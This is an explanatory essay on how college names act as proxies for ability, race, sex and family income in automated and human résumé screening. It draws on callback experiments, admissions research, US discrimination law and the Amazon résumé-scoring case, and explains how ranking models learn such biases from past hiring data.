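# College Names in Automated Hiring: Ivy League, HBCU and Women's College Signals and Their Fairness

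## What a college name tells a screener

Automated résumé screening uses software to sort, score or reject job applications before a person looks at them. Large employers use it because they receive so many applications. In 2024, Google received more than 3 million and the consulting firm McKinsey about 1 million, according to Manasturean's *Help Wanted, Screened by Algorithms*. Almost every résumé for a graduate job names a college, and the software processes that name along with the job titles, skills and dates.

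The college signal is whatever a screener, human or automated, infers about a candidate from the name of their college. The inference may concern ability, but it may also concern race, sex or family background, because American colleges differ widely in who attends them. People arguing about fairness often conflate three questions: whether a screener reacts to the college, which colleges benefit, and whether the reaction is justified. An experiment can answer the first two. Whether the reaction is justified depends on evidence about job performance and, for employers in the United States, on discrimination law.

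### The Ivy League, HBCUs and women's colleges

The Ivy League consists of eight private universities in the northeastern United States: Brown, Columbia, Cornell, Dartmouth, Harvard, Pennsylvania, Princeton and Yale. It began as a sports league. *The Origins of the “Ivy League”* (Karel, 2015) traces the phrase "ivy colleges" to a New York sportswriter in 1933 and gives February 1954 as the league's accepted founding date. MIT and Stanford are not members, so a literal search for Ivy League graduates will miss theirs. Researchers often prefer the label "Ivy-Plus", which adds Stanford, MIT, Duke and the University of Chicago.

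The Ivy League's 2021 entering class had only 13,634 students, according to federal data in *Increasing Economic Diversity at Ivy League Schools Shouldn't Be That Hard* (2023). Of these, 18.5% received a Pell Grant, the federal grant for students from low- and moderate-income families, compared with about 40% at all other US institutions. *Diversifying Society's Leaders?* (Chetty, Deming and Friedman, 2026) linked admissions records to tax returns and found that children from the richest 1% of families were more than twice as likely to attend an Ivy-Plus college as middle-class children with comparable test scores. Children from the richest 1% made up 15.8% of Ivy-Plus students in the working-paper version (Chetty, Deming and Friedman, 2023). That figure covers people due to finish high school between 2011 and 2015, who are now around thirty and well represented among job applicants. Only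 3.8% of Ivy-Plus students came from the poorest fifth of families, according to a Goldman Sachs report cited by Fortune (2023).

Almost all of 17 highly selective colleges recently reported more low-income students, according to Fortune (2025). But Park, in *Economic Diversity Is Ticking Up at Elite Colleges. Why?*, attributes most of the gain to a 2024 change in the Pell Grant formula that let more students qualify.

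The racial makeup of the Ivy League is also changing. VerBruggen (2026), in *The Students for Fair Admissions Fallout*, found that full-time first-year students in fall 2024 were about 37% white, 32% Asian, 15% Hispanic and 8% Black, excluding international students and those of unknown race. The Black share had been about 11% a year earlier, in the last class admitted before the Supreme Court's 2023 ruling against racial preferences in admissions took effect. It has kept falling at some campuses, dropping between 2023 and 2025 from 18% to 11.5% at Harvard and from 9% to 5% at Princeton, according to an Associated Press analysis cited in the Journal of Blacks in Higher Education's *Recent Declines in Black First-Year Enrollments at Highly Selective Colleges and Universities*. All eight universities admit both men and women, so a screener can infer little about an applicant's sex from an Ivy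 name.

Historically Black colleges and universities (HBCUs) are institutions founded before 1964 mainly to educate Black Americans. Most opened when segregation barred Black students from other colleges. In 2025 there were 100 HBCUs, and 71.3% of their 304,111 students in fall 2024 were Black, according to the Postsecondary National Policy Institute's *Historically Black Colleges and Universities (HBCUs)* (2026). Women made up 64% of enrolment in 2022, according to *Historically Black Colleges and Universities* from the federal National Center for Education Statistics (NCES). The income profile is close to the reverse of the Ivy League's. In 2019–20, 67.9% of HBCU students received a Pell Grant. Using tax data that cover roughly half of four-year HBCUs, the White House (2024) noted that about 24% of students at the average HBCU come from the poorest fifth of families, more than twice the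 rate at the average four-year college.

The HBCU label reflects a college's history, though, and some campuses have changed. The Pew Research Center points out that West Virginia State, an HBCU by law, now serves mainly white students.

Women's colleges have no single definition. Pew Research Center's *A look at women's colleges in the U.S.* describes most of them as institutions founded to educate women. Pew counts 31 in fall 2022, down from more than 200 in the mid-twentieth century. They had 67,290 students that fall, 93.4% of them women, according to NCES. At Wellesley and Smith, the share was above 98%. Almost a quarter of the 67,290 students attended Texas Woman's University, which is public and therefore cannot reject men for their sex. NCES does not break this count down by race or family income. Pew notes that women's colleges often serve students who rely on financial aid, but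 a single average would poorly represent a group that ranges from Wellesley to Bennett College in North Carolina, which had 168 students.

Bennett is both a women's college and an HBCU, as is Spelman College in Atlanta, which has about 3,100 students. Morehouse College, next to Spelman, is an HBCU for men. "Spelman" on a résumé therefore suggests that the applicant is a Black woman, and "Morehouse" a Black man, about as clearly as any first name would.

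### Skill and group membership in the same word

An employer might take a college name as evidence of skill because the college may have admitted only strong students or taught them well. The name is then a proxy, a neutral-looking fact that stands in for something the employer cannot observe. Admissions data support the first reason. Applicants to the Ivy-Plus colleges that Chetty and colleagues studied averaged 1374 on the SAT, the main US college entrance test, against 991 for all test takers, and most of those applicants were not admitted. Whether this advantage carries over into job performance is a separate question.

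Admission to a selective college reflects family income as well as ability. Only 7.3% of students with test scores like those of Ivy-Plus students came from the richest 1% of families, yet those families supplied more than twice that share of the places. In an average entering class of 1,650, Chetty and colleagues counted 261 students from the top 1%. There would have been 93 if students with equal scores had attended at equal rates. Most of the surplus came from admissions decisions. Preference for the children of alumni accounted for 46% of the admissions advantage, recruitment of athletes for another 24%, and higher ratings for things like extracurricular activities for the rest. An employer who treats an Ivy degree as a test score is therefore partly rewarding parental income. The effect varies by college, and at MIT, students with the same test score were almost equally likely to attend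 whatever their parents' income.

A college's name is also a proxy for group membership. The Postsecondary National Policy Institute's figures imply that about 12% of all US college students are Black (the 216,814 Black students at HBCUs are 9% of all Black students, and total enrolment is some 19.7 million). Knowing only that a student attends an HBCU raises the probability that the student is Black from 12% to 71%, while knowing only that the student attends a different kind of college lowers it only slightly, to about 11%. A screener that marked down HBCU graduates would directly affect only about one Black graduate in eleven. Women's colleges are a more extreme case, since the name identifies the student's sex almost with certainty but fewer than four US students in a thousand attend one.

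A company could audit its screener by comparing average scores for Black and white applicants, find them close, and still miss that the screener treats Howard graduates badly, because there are too few of them to move the average.

### Where the name enters automated screening

The crudest way a college name affects screening is through a recruiter's filter. Applicant databases let recruiters search by conditions, such as a bachelor's degree and a college from a chosen list, and an applicant who fails a condition never appears in the results. A filter at least leaves a record of which colleges someone chose, and others can inspect it.

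Before a filter can work, a parser must turn the résumé into fields such as employer, dates, degree and college. A parser typically looks for text that resembles an institution's name and matches it against a standard list, to which a vendor could attach a ranking or a tier. Parsing errors can affect the outcome. "Penn" might mean the University of Pennsylvania or Penn State, and if a small college is missing from the list, the parser may leave the field blank, which a later step could treat as no degree.

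Developers train a ranking model on past résumés with labels, such as which applicants the firm hired. An algorithm adjusts the model's numerical weights until its scores reproduce those labels as well as possible. If the firm used to hire mainly from a few colleges, their names, or words that tend to occur with them, acquire positive weights, even though nobody decided to favour those colleges. Similarly, Iso, Pezeshkpour and colleagues (2025) report in *Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching* that Amazon's abandoned hiring tool penalised résumés containing the word "women" because its training data came from a period of mostly male hiring.

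Text-similarity systems work differently again. They convert the résumé and the job advertisement into vectors, long lists of numbers that represent the content of each text, and rank applicants by how closely the two vectors point in the same direction:

$$\text{similarity}(r, j) = \frac{r \cdot j}{\lVert r \rVert \, \lVert j \rVert}$$

where *r* is the résumé's vector and *j* the advertisement's. The college name contributes to *r* just as every other word does. No advertisement for an accountant mentions Smith College, but if "Smith College" occurs in the training text near words that are rare in accounting advertisements, the name could lower the similarity slightly. The effect may well be small. It is also hard to predict, even in its direction, and no one field or weight isolates it.

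The newest method is to give a large language model the whole résumé and the job description and ask for a score. The prompt that Iso and colleagues used is a fair specimen. It requests a rating from 1 (poor match) to 10 (excellent match) and names "educational background" first among the factors to consider, ahead of work experience and technical skills. A model whose score moves with the college is arguably following that instruction, although the phrase could just as well mean the degree and the subject. The prompt also demands the score and nothing else, so the output contains no explanation of what the college contributed. (An explanation might not have been reliable anyway.)

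Employers can chain these methods, with a filter before a ranking model, for example, and then the same college name counts more than once.

### The counterfactual résumé test

Since a score comes without its reasons, researchers find out what a college contributes by changing it. In a counterfactual résumé test they take a résumé, replace one detail, leave every other word alone, and put both versions through the same screener. Any systematic difference in the result must come from the detail they changed. For colleges A and B and *n* résumés, the average effect is

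$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl[s(r_i, A) - s(r_i, B)\bigr]$$

where *s* is the screener's score for résumé *i* with the given college on it. If A and B differ only in their standing, Δ is the prestige effect. If the screener returns a yes or no, the corresponding measure is the interview-rate gap, the difference in percentage points between the shares of the two groups that it recommends for interview.

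Economists first ran tests of this kind on human employers. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's 2004 experiment, which Iso and colleagues cite as a model for their own, applicants with Black-sounding names received fewer callbacks than similarly qualified applicants with white-sounding names. Software is much better suited to these tests because it can score thousands of copies of a résumé, each in isolation, while a human recruiter would notice two résumés that were identical except for the college.

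The hard part is choosing what to swap. Iso and colleagues began with 400 pairs of real job descriptions and résumés from 40 occupational groups, and replaced the colleges with names from four lists:

- Ivy League: Harvard, Yale, Princeton and Columbia
- HBCUs: Howard, Spelman, Morehouse and North Carolina A&T
- women's colleges: Wellesley, Smith, Bryn Mawr and Mount Holyoke
- lesser-known colleges: Central Arkansas, Western Carolina, Eastern Michigan and Southern Illinois

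Replacing Harvard with Howard on a résumé changes both the college's prestige and the applicant's likely race, so either could explain a lower score for Howard. Comparing Howard with a predominantly white institution (a college whose students are, or historically were, mostly white) of similar standing comes closer to isolating race. Two of the four colleges on the HBCU list are single-sex, so an average over the list also mixes in some information about sex. Some swaps produce résumés that hardly ever occur, such as one with a man's name and a bachelor's degree from Wellesley, and a screener's response to these may not show how it scores ordinary applicants.

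Even a clean test can show only that Princeton adds, say, half a point over Eastern Michigan. However the test is designed, its scores can't show whether Princeton graduates do the job better by a corresponding amount.

### Disparate treatment, disparate impact and an invented example

US employment law has two theories of discrimination, and a college signal can fall under either. Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of a protected trait, and intent is central to it. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers race, color, religion, sex and national origin. A recruiter who excluded Howard graduates because they were likely to be Black would be engaging in disparate treatment, even if the filter did not include the word "race", because the college would be a proxy for race. Title VII does not cover family income or the college a person attended, so a screener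 that favours the children of the rich through their colleges does not violate it on that ground alone.

Disparate impact concerns a neutral practice that disproportionately excludes a protected group, whether or not the employer intended it. The theory goes back to *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, a 1971 Supreme Court case about educational credentials. The company required a high school diploma and aptitude tests for internal promotions, which kept most of its Black employees out of the better positions. Manasturean describes three steps in a disparate impact case. First, the plaintiff identifies a specific neutral practice and shows that it has a statistically significant impact on a protected group. The employer can then answer that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Even then, the plaintiff can win by identifying an alternative that would serve the employer's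 needs without such an impact and that the employer refused to adopt.

As a first check, US regulators have long used a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, which flags a practice when one group's selection rate is below 80% of the rate of the most-selected group. In an invented example, 800 white and 200 Black applicants seek a job, and the employer's software passes only Ivy League graduates. The example also includes a second screen, a short work-sample test, for comparison.

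| Screen (all numbers invented) | White applicants who pass | Black applicants who pass | Ratio of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ivy-only filter | 40 of 800 (5%) | 4 of 200 (2%) | 0.40 |
| Work-sample test | 40 of 800 (5%) | 9 of 200 (4.5%) | 0.90 |

The filter's ratio of 0.40 is half the 0.80 threshold, so it fails the four-fifths rule. Eight Black applicants, instead of four, would have had to pass to meet the threshold. With numbers this small, a lawyer for the employer could argue that the gap arose by chance. A standard test for the difference between two proportions puts the gap at about 1.85 standard errors, just short of the 1.96 conventionally required for statistical significance. With ten times as many applicants and the same pass rates, the gap would be nearly six standard errors, and chance would no longer be a plausible explanation. Real pools would also contain more than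 two groups. VerBruggen found that Asian students make up 32% of Ivy first-years, several times their share of the US population, so Asian applicants might well have the highest pass rate, and the rule would then compare every other group's rate with theirs.

If the plaintiff gets past that step, the employer must show that the filter is related to the job. Arguing that Ivy graduates are clever is unlikely to be enough, because the filter also rejects every clever applicant from anywhere else. The employer would need evidence that Ivy graduates do this particular work better. Even then, the plaintiff could point to the work-sample test as an alternative, since it passes about as many people, measures the skill directly and has a ratio of 0.90. The employer would be in a weak position if it knew about the test, could have used it at reasonable cost and kept the Ivy filter anyway.

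## How human employers weigh college prestige, and whether it predicts performance

Human recruiters favoured certain colleges long before software did, and hardly anyone asked them for evidence that those colleges' graduates did the job better. Their preferences matter for automated screening because developers train ranking models on past hiring decisions. They are also the natural benchmark for a screener's fairness, because a screener that favours Princeton makes hiring less fair only if the recruiter it replaces favoured Princeton less.

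### Callbacks by race and college

In *Discrimination in the credential society* (2015), Gaddis tested how employers weigh an elite degree against race by sending pairs of invented applications to 1,008 job openings in three US metropolitan regions. Some applicants had a degree from Harvard, Stanford or Duke, and others from a less selective public university in the same part of the country (UMass Amherst, UC Riverside or UNC Greensboro). First names such as Jalen and Nia suggested a Black applicant, and names such as Caleb and Aubrey suggested a white one. The applicants' other qualifications were equivalent. Since none of the six universities is an HBCU, Gaddis could vary race and college prestige separately.

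These are the shares of applications that drew a response from the employer, rounded to whole percentages:

| | Elite university | Less selective university |
|---|---|---|
| White-sounding name | 18% | 11% |
| Black-sounding name | 13% | 7% |

A white graduate of an elite university could expect one response for about every six applications, compared with one for about every fifteen for a Black graduate of a less selective university.

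An elite degree raised response rates for both groups by six or seven percentage points. Black applicants from elite universities did about as well as white applicants from less selective ones. The two-point difference between them could easily be due to chance in an experiment of this size. So an elite degree made up for the racial penalty only when Black applicants who had one were compared with white applicants who didn't. Among applicants with the same kind of degree, the racial gap was four or five points at both levels. Black applicants got responses at roughly 0.6 times the white rate with a less selective degree and 0.7 times with an elite one. Either ratio would fail the four-fifths rule if an employer chose interviewees at those rates. Gaddis also found that when employers did respond to Black applicants, the jobs tended to have lower salaries and less prestige.

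Mihut (2021), in *Does prestige lead to discrimination in the labor market?*, cites a 2013 version of the experiment with lower response rates, 10% for the elite universities and 6.4% for the others. Their ratio, about 1.6, is close to the one in the table.

A model trained to predict these responses would give positive weight to both "Harvard" and "Caleb". Deleting first names from the résumés would remove the preference for "Caleb" but not the preference for "Harvard".

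The white advantage was more than a third in Gaddis's experiment, even among elite graduates, but applicants whom employers would assume to be white had an average advantage of only 9.5% in a larger and more recent experiment, according to HR Brew's *Assumed white job applicants receive 9.5% more interview offers on average* (2024). The studies covered different employers and jobs, so the difference does not show that discrimination has declined. Adina Sterling of Columbia Business School told HR Brew that employers should respond with technology and standardised selection. That is a reasonable argument for automated screening, provided that the standard procedure does not reproduce the preferences of the recruiters it replaces.

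Mihut's own experiment found no clear preference for prestige among employers. Mihut sent 2,400 invented applications to 1,200 entry-level jobs in IT and accounting in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. Each employer received one résumé that closely matched the job's usual requirements and one that matched them poorly. Mihut randomly assigned each résumé a high-ranked or a lower-ranked university in the same city. The well-matched résumés were 79% more likely to get a callback. The university's rank made no statistically significant difference, and Mihut found no sign that prestige helped either the well-matched or the poorly matched résumés.

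Mihut's result conflicts with Gaddis's less than it seems to. Mihut left out Harvard, Stanford and MIT, partly because some of the most prestigious universities offer no accounting degree. The American high-ranked university was in the national top 40 and the lower-ranked one was still respectable, so the gap between them was smaller than the gap between Harvard and UMass Amherst. Mihut also could not trace 45% of the calls to the applicants' phone numbers. Losing callbacks at random would not create a false prestige effect, but it would make a modest real one harder to detect. *Does university prestige lead to discrimination in the labour market?* (2021), a summary by ESRI, the research institute that hosts the paper, says that prestige "did not matter", but a non-significant result cannot establish that.

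Still, part of the difference may be real. Employers can learn most of what they need from an accounting résumé that lists the right software and coursework, so the college's name adds less. Mihut also reports on an earlier British experiment by Jackson, who applied to 2,560 companies and got callback rates of 2.1% for a high-ranked university and 0.8% for a low-ranked one. Gaddis also found a difference in this direction, but Jackson received too few callbacks for a statistical test.

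Gaddis's design would also work for comparing Howard with a predominantly white institution of similar standing, but apparently nobody has run that field experiment on human employers, and probably nobody has run one with a women's college either. The nearest evidence is about applicants' own behavior. *Study Shows "Resumé Whitening" Increases Chance of Employers Contacting Job Applicants* (Journal of Blacks in Higher Education, 2016) describes research from the University of Toronto and Stanford on Black applicants who remove signs of their race from a résumé, for example by listing a graduate degree from a predominantly white institution and leaving out the undergraduate degree from a Black one.

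Résumés "whitened" to obscure the applicant's race drew more responses. The researchers changed names and activities on their test résumés, so the result does not show the effect of removing an HBCU alone. It does suggest that some graduates expect the college's name to count against them. Omitting the college could backfire with an automated screener if the missing entry is treated as no bachelor's degree.

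### School lists at elite firms

A callback experiment cannot show what happens when an employer ignores most colleges from the start. For *Pedigree* (2015), the sociologist Lauren Rivera studied this at leading American investment banks, consulting firms and law firms, through scores of interviews and first-hand observation of hiring. The observation included nine months inside one firm, according to Marketplace's *How elite students get elite jobs* (2015).

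The firms recruited heavily every year at a few "core" colleges and interviewed smaller numbers at a longer list of "target" colleges. Students from other colleges could apply through the website, but staff often did not read those applications unless someone inside the firm vouched for the applicant. According to a Times Higher Education review of the book *Pedigree*, firms also gave universities large "gifts" in return for access to their students.

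In *Ivies, Extracurriculars, and Exclusion*, Rivera (2011) found that employers credited students with superior ability for getting into a top university, more or less regardless of what they did there. According to a review of Rivera's book in The Conversation, evaluators were content to "outsource" the judgement of ability to the admissions office. Rivera's paper also reports that no criterion was more common than educational credentials when employers invited and screened résumés.

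A degree from a super-elite university was not enough, because nearly everyone in the pile had one. The firms also screened applicants on sports, hobbies and other activities, and favoured activities that took years of time and money. An article from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society calls such activities "a double filter on social class", because elite colleges weigh them in admissions and the firms weigh them again in hiring. As a result, working-class Harvard graduates usually do not compete on equal terms with richer classmates, according to an interview in Inside Higher Ed.

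School lists also distort the data that a firm could use to build a model. A bank that hires almost entirely from twenty colleges has performance reviews for graduates of those twenty and hardly anyone else. A model trained on those reviews cannot reliably estimate how a graduate of Eastern Michigan would have done. Testing the model on the same staff will not reveal the problem, because so few of them attended other colleges.

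Around 2022, when applicants were scarce, many employers said that "talent is everywhere" and recruited more widely. Some have since gone back to recruiting from a short list of colleges. *'Employers are increasingly turning to degree and GPA' in hiring* (Angelo, 2026) cites a 2025 survey of more than 150 companies by the recruiting-research firm Veris Insights, in which 26% used such a list, up from 17% in 2022. If the 2022 survey was about as large, the rise amounts to 13 or 14 firms, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Changes at individual companies also support the trend. GE Appliances used to visit 45 to 50 colleges a year and now concentrates on 15. McKinsey is holding in-person events at a short list of 20 colleges and has removed the line "We hire people, not degrees" from its careers page.

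Employers consider location as well as prestige, because travel is expensive and they want new staff to work in person. Angelo notes that firms look first at elite colleges and then at those near their offices. The financial technology company Bill, for example, recruits around San Jose and Draper, Utah.

The same survey found a larger change in how firms choose colleges, with the share that made diversity a priority falling from nearly 60% in 2022 to 31% in 2025, according to Slashdot's *Elite Colleges Are Back at the Top of the List*. *Job pipelines for Black and Latino students 'dry up'* (Kastenbaum, 2026) reports that finance firms no longer ask specifically to meet students from under-represented groups at Occidental College in Los Angeles, as they once did. Part of the retreat stems from a misunderstanding of the Supreme Court's 2023 ruling, which concerned college admissions. In a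 Columbia Business School survey, half of the human resources professionals who knew of the ruling believed that it applied to workplaces. A firm that visits fewer campuses, and gives diversity less weight in choosing them, will probably visit fewer HBCUs. Its next ranking model will then have fewer HBCU graduates among its examples of successful hires.

### Three meanings of "better graduates"

Suppose a firm's Ivy League graduates get better performance reviews than its other staff. People use facts like this to support three different claims, each of which needs different evidence. Let *Y* be job performance, *C* the college and *X* everything else on the résumé.

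- The average difference between graduates of colleges A and B is $E[Y \mid C=A] - E[Y \mid C=B]$.
- The effect of attending is $E[Y(A) - Y(B)]$, where *Y*(A) is how well a person would perform after going to A, and *Y*(B) how well the same person would perform after going to B.
- The added information is $E[Y \mid C=A, X] - E[Y \mid C=B, X]$, the difference that remains between applicants whose résumés are otherwise the same.

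A college's name helps an employer choose among applicants if it adds information to the rest of the résumé. Even when graduates of different colleges perform very differently on average, the name can add almost nothing if the grades, internships and skills on the résumé already account for that difference. The name can also add a lot when the college taught its students nothing, because the admissions office saw essays and references that the employer will never see.

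Average differences in career outcomes between elite-college graduates and other people are the easiest evidence to find, and some are very large. Fewer than half of one percent of Americans attend an Ivy-Plus college, but Chetty and colleagues find that graduates of these colleges make up more than 10% of Fortune 500 chief executives and a quarter of US senators. These figures don't measure how well people do their jobs, and hiring from a list of favored schools could produce such figures by itself.

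The management researcher Vas Taras and co-authors came closer to measuring performance. They followed 28,339 students from 294 universities in 79 countries for two months as the students worked in international online teams on consulting projects for real companies. In an article reprinted by the NZ Herald, they report that performance improved by 1.9% for every 1,000 places higher a student's university stood in Webometrics, a ranking of more than 30,000 institutions, after controlling for age, gender and year of study. Students from a top university did 19% better than those from an average one, but the two universities are about 10,000 places apart.

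Few employers choose between candidates that far apart. At the same rate, students from universities 300 places apart would differ by about 0.6%. That assumes a linear relationship, but the difference per place could be larger near the top, where universities a few places apart may have very different students. The subjects were also students working online in teams for two months, which is a weak guide to performance over several years in a job.

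Taras and co-authors then asked where the advantage came from. Students at higher-ranked universities had higher cognitive test scores, better English and more international experience, much of which they probably had before they enrolled. They also wrote better and knew more about the project's subject, which may reflect teaching. They were no more motivated, and some were less friendly and more prone to conflict. The 1.9% in the main comparison is an average difference, adjusted for a few factors but not for test scores or writing skill. An employer who tested applicants' writing would already have captured some of that difference.

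Pissaris, Dong and colleagues, including Taras (2025), examined 490 teams of business students in *Academic pedigree diversity and global virtual team dynamics and performance*. They found that mixing students from universities of different standing led to subgroups, more conflict and lower performance. An employer might take this as a reason to hire from only one tier, but the finding would support choosing the lower tier as much as the higher one.

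### What attending an elite college causes

To estimate the effect of attending a prestigious college, researchers need people who could equally well have gone there or elsewhere. Chetty and colleagues compared applicants who were admitted from the waiting lists of Ivy-Plus colleges with those who were not. The comparison is sound only if the colleges chose among these applicants for reasons unrelated to their prospects, such as an orchestra's need for a particular instrument.

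The researchers tested that assumption by looking at how other Ivy-Plus colleges treated the same applicants. If the students one college admitted from its waiting list had been stronger, other colleges should also have admitted them more often, but they did not.

Chetty and colleagues found that attending an Ivy-Plus college instead of the average flagship public university raised a student's chance of reaching the top 1% of earners by 50%. It also nearly doubled the chance of attending an elite graduate school and almost tripled the chance of working at a prestigious firm. But in their working paper, getting in from the waiting list had only a small and statistically insignificant effect on graduates' average position in the earnings distribution. Earlier studies compared students who were admitted to the same colleges but attended different ones, and also found little effect on average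 earnings. Attending an Ivy-Plus college seems to improve the chance of a very successful career more than it raises average earnings.

The near-tripling is weak evidence of merit for an Ivy-only filter because of how the researchers define a prestigious firm. They count a firm as prestigious if it employs an unusually large share of Ivy-Plus graduates without paying exceptionally high wages. If those firms hire from school lists, their preference for the name would raise the figure even if the graduates worked no better than anyone else. Some of the effect on top earnings could arise the same way, since banks and consulting firms are among the most direct routes to a very high income. The study shows that the name, the teaching and the contacts together change careers, but it cannot show how much of that change comes from a change in ability.

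The paper's findings on admissions are more useful to an employer. After controlling for the college attended, the researchers found that children of alumni, recruited athletes and applicants with high non-academic ratings did no better after college than comparable applicants, and sometimes did worse. Test scores and academic ratings strongly predicted later success. In a simulation, the researchers removed the admissions advantages of these three groups and filled the places with students who had the same spread of test scores. The share of graduates reaching the top of the income distribution stayed about the same, and the share working at prestigious firms rose.

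An Ivy degree therefore combines one good predictor, the test score, with several useless ones. An employer could ask for the score directly, but that would not settle whether using it is fair. Chetty and colleagues acknowledge that richer families can buy test preparation, and one of the requirements at issue in *Griggs* was an aptitude test.

The difference between an average and an effect also matters for HBCUs. In *HBCU Enrollment and Longer-Term Outcomes*, Edwards, Ortagus and colleagues (2023) used records of nearly 1.2 million Black students who took the SAT between 2004 and 2010. They compared students who enrolled at an HBCU with students who did not but had similar backgrounds and had applied to similar sets of colleges. Those who enrolled at an HBCU were 14.6 percentage points more likely to earn a bachelor's degree and about twice as likely to earn a degree in science, technology,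 engineering or mathematics. Their household income at around age 30 was 5% higher.

The gains were largest for students with SAT scores below the sample median of about 870, who tended to enrol at less selective HBCUs. A ranking by admissions scores would put those colleges near the bottom despite those gains. However, the students' alternative was often a two-year college or no college at all, and the design relies on the researchers having measured everything relevant to that choice. When a recruiter compares two people who both hold bachelor's degrees, most of the 14.6-point gain already shows on their résumés. Edwards and colleagues show that an HBCU's low average test score is poor evidence about the quality of its teaching, but not that an HBCU graduate will outperform someone with the same degree from elsewhere.

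### The employer's case for prestige, and the reply

The best argument for using a college's name in hiring is that it costs employers little and they often don't know much else about an applicant. A new graduate may have one internship and a list of courses, and a large firm may have thousands of such applicants. The college has already spent money on selecting its students. AI has strengthened the argument because applicants now use it to write résumés that look alike. Angelo reports that some recruiters have turned to prestige to tell them apart. A degree is also easier to verify than a claim to be a strong communicator.

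A simple statistical model shows how far the argument goes. Suppose that ability among the graduates of a college follows a bell curve with average *m* and variance σ², and that the employer has a test that measures each applicant's ability with error variance τ². The best estimate of an applicant's ability combines the college average with the applicant's own test result *t*:

$$\hat{q} = w\,m + (1-w)\,t, \qquad w = \frac{\tau^2}{\sigma^2 + \tau^2}$$

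The weight *w* on the college shrinks as the test becomes more accurate. In an invented example, two colleges' graduates average 70 and 60, with a standard deviation of 10 within each college. With no test, the employer's estimates for applicants from the two colleges differ by 10 points. If the test has a standard error of 10, *w* is 0.5, and the estimates for two applicants with the same test result, one from each college, differ by 5 points. If the standard error is 5, *w* falls to 0.2 and the difference to 2 points.

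The employer is right that ignoring the college would throw away some information. But in the model, using it means that two people with identical test results can get different estimates because of how their classmates tend to perform. The calculation is also valid only if *m* is the true average for the work in question, and a recruiter who bases *m* on a college's reputation could be far off.

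Taras and co-authors report in the NZ Herald that graduates of the ten top US colleges earn an average of $72,160 early in their careers, 47% more than the $48,960 for graduates of ten colleges in the City University of New York system. That is a high price for a small gain in performance. They advise employers to look for the "right" students at lower-ranked universities instead of taking "anyone" from a better one, and to test the technical and interpersonal skills that the job needs. They accept that in some jobs even a 2% improvement would justify the salary. An employer using this argument to establish business necessity would need to show that the job was one of these.

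Saving time is a weaker reason to screen by college when software does the screening. A recruiter with 3,000 résumés and an afternoon has to discard most of them on some crude ground, but a language model can read them all in full, and an employer can give every applicant an online work-sample test. AI-written résumés create a real difficulty, but a supervised test addresses it more directly than a list of colleges does.

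The case for considering college prestige is weakest for experienced applicants. An employer can learn far more from ten years of work than from an admissions decision made when the applicant was seventeen, so the college should count for almost nothing by then. But its name stays on the résumé, and a model trained mainly on new graduates may give it as much weight as it would for a new graduate.

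## Amazon's abandoned résumé scorer and women's college graduates

The best-known case of software marking applicants down for their college involved Amazon and women's colleges. Almost everything known about it comes from one news report, *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), which Reuters published that October.

Five people familiar with the project told Reuters that Amazon had been building programs to review résumés since 2014. A team in Edinburgh, which grew to about a dozen people, wanted software that could search the web for candidates worth recruiting. The tool rated candidates from one to five stars. One of the sources said people at Amazon wanted to feed in 100 résumés, get back the top five and hire those.

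The team built 500 models, each for a particular job function and location, and trained them to recognise some 50,000 terms from past candidates' résumés. Amazon had received these résumés over ten years, mostly from men. The models gave little weight to skills that most IT applicants shared, such as knowing common programming languages. They favoured verbs like "executed" and "captured", which appeared more often on male engineers' résumés.

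By 2015 Amazon had realised that its ratings for software developers and other technical jobs were not gender-neutral. A résumé scored lower if it contained the word "women's", for instance because the applicant had captained a women's chess club. Graduates of two women's colleges also received lower ratings. Amazon edited the programs to make them neutral to these terms, but the sources said the programs might still sort candidates in other discriminatory ways. The models also often recommended unqualified people, and their results were almost random. Amazon disbanded the team by the start of 2017.

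Accounts differ on how recruiters used the tool. The sources said that recruiters looked at its recommendations when searching for new hires but never relied solely on them. Amazon said that the tool "was never used by Amazon recruiters to evaluate candidates," but it did not elaborate or dispute that recruiters had looked at the recommendations. In an early version of the story, carried by Arab News, the company instead declined to comment on the tool. The sources' account and Amazon's could both be true if recruiters used the rankings to find people to approach and not to judge applicants. Nobody has shown that a particular graduate of a women's college lost a job because of the tool.

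### How past hiring becomes a penalty

Dastin does not specify what outcome the models predicted. The Spoke's *Is AI Sexist?*, an essay by a computer science professor at Wellesley, assumes that they learned to tell the applicants Amazon had hired from those it had rejected. A simple model of that kind records which terms appear on each résumé and gives each term *k* a weight $b_k$:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = b_0 + \sum_k b_k x_k$$

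Here *p* is the estimated probability that the firm would hire the applicant, and $x_k$ is 1 if the résumé contains term *k* and 0 if it doesn't. Training fits the weights to the firm's past decisions. With only one term in the model, the best weight is the logarithm of an odds ratio:

$$b = \ln\frac{h_1/r_1}{h_0/r_0}$$

where $h_1$ and $r_1$ are the numbers of hired and rejected applicants whose résumés contain the term, and $h_0$ and $r_0$ are the numbers for everyone else. The weight is negative whenever the term is rarer among the hired than among the rejected.

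In a hypothetical example, 8,000 men and 2,000 women applied to a firm, which hired 900 of the men (11.25%) and 100 of the women (5%). Sixty of the women attended the same women's college, and the firm hired three of them, also 5%. The table shows the weight each of three terms would get in a model containing only that term.

| Term on the résumé (all numbers invented) | Hired | Rejected | Weight |
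|---|---|---|---|
| Name of the women's college | 3 | 57 | −0.75 |
| "women's" | 20 | 380 | −0.77 |
| "executed" | 380 | 3,220 | +0.10 |

A weight of −0.75 multiplies an applicant's odds of being hired by 0.47, so an even chance drops to 32%.

The college's graduates did exactly as well as the firm's other female applicants, so the penalty doesn't reflect anything about the college itself. The model has no input for sex, and the college's name serves as a partial proxy for it. If the developers had included sex as an input, the weight on the college would be exactly zero and the penalty would fall on all 2,000 women directly, which would be plain disparate treatment. Leaving sex out hides the penalty and concentrates it on the women whose résumés reveal their sex. The word "executed" gains a positive weight in the same way. In the example, 40% of men and 20% of women use it, and within each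 sex it makes no difference to the hiring rate.

If Amazon's model compared hired with rejected applicants, women must have had a lower success rate in the training data, for good reasons or bad ones. The common explanation, that most of the training résumés came from men, isn't enough by itself. If the invented firm had hired 10% of each sex, including six of the college's 60 graduates, the college's weight would be zero even though four in five applicants were men. Dastin gives no hiring rates by sex.

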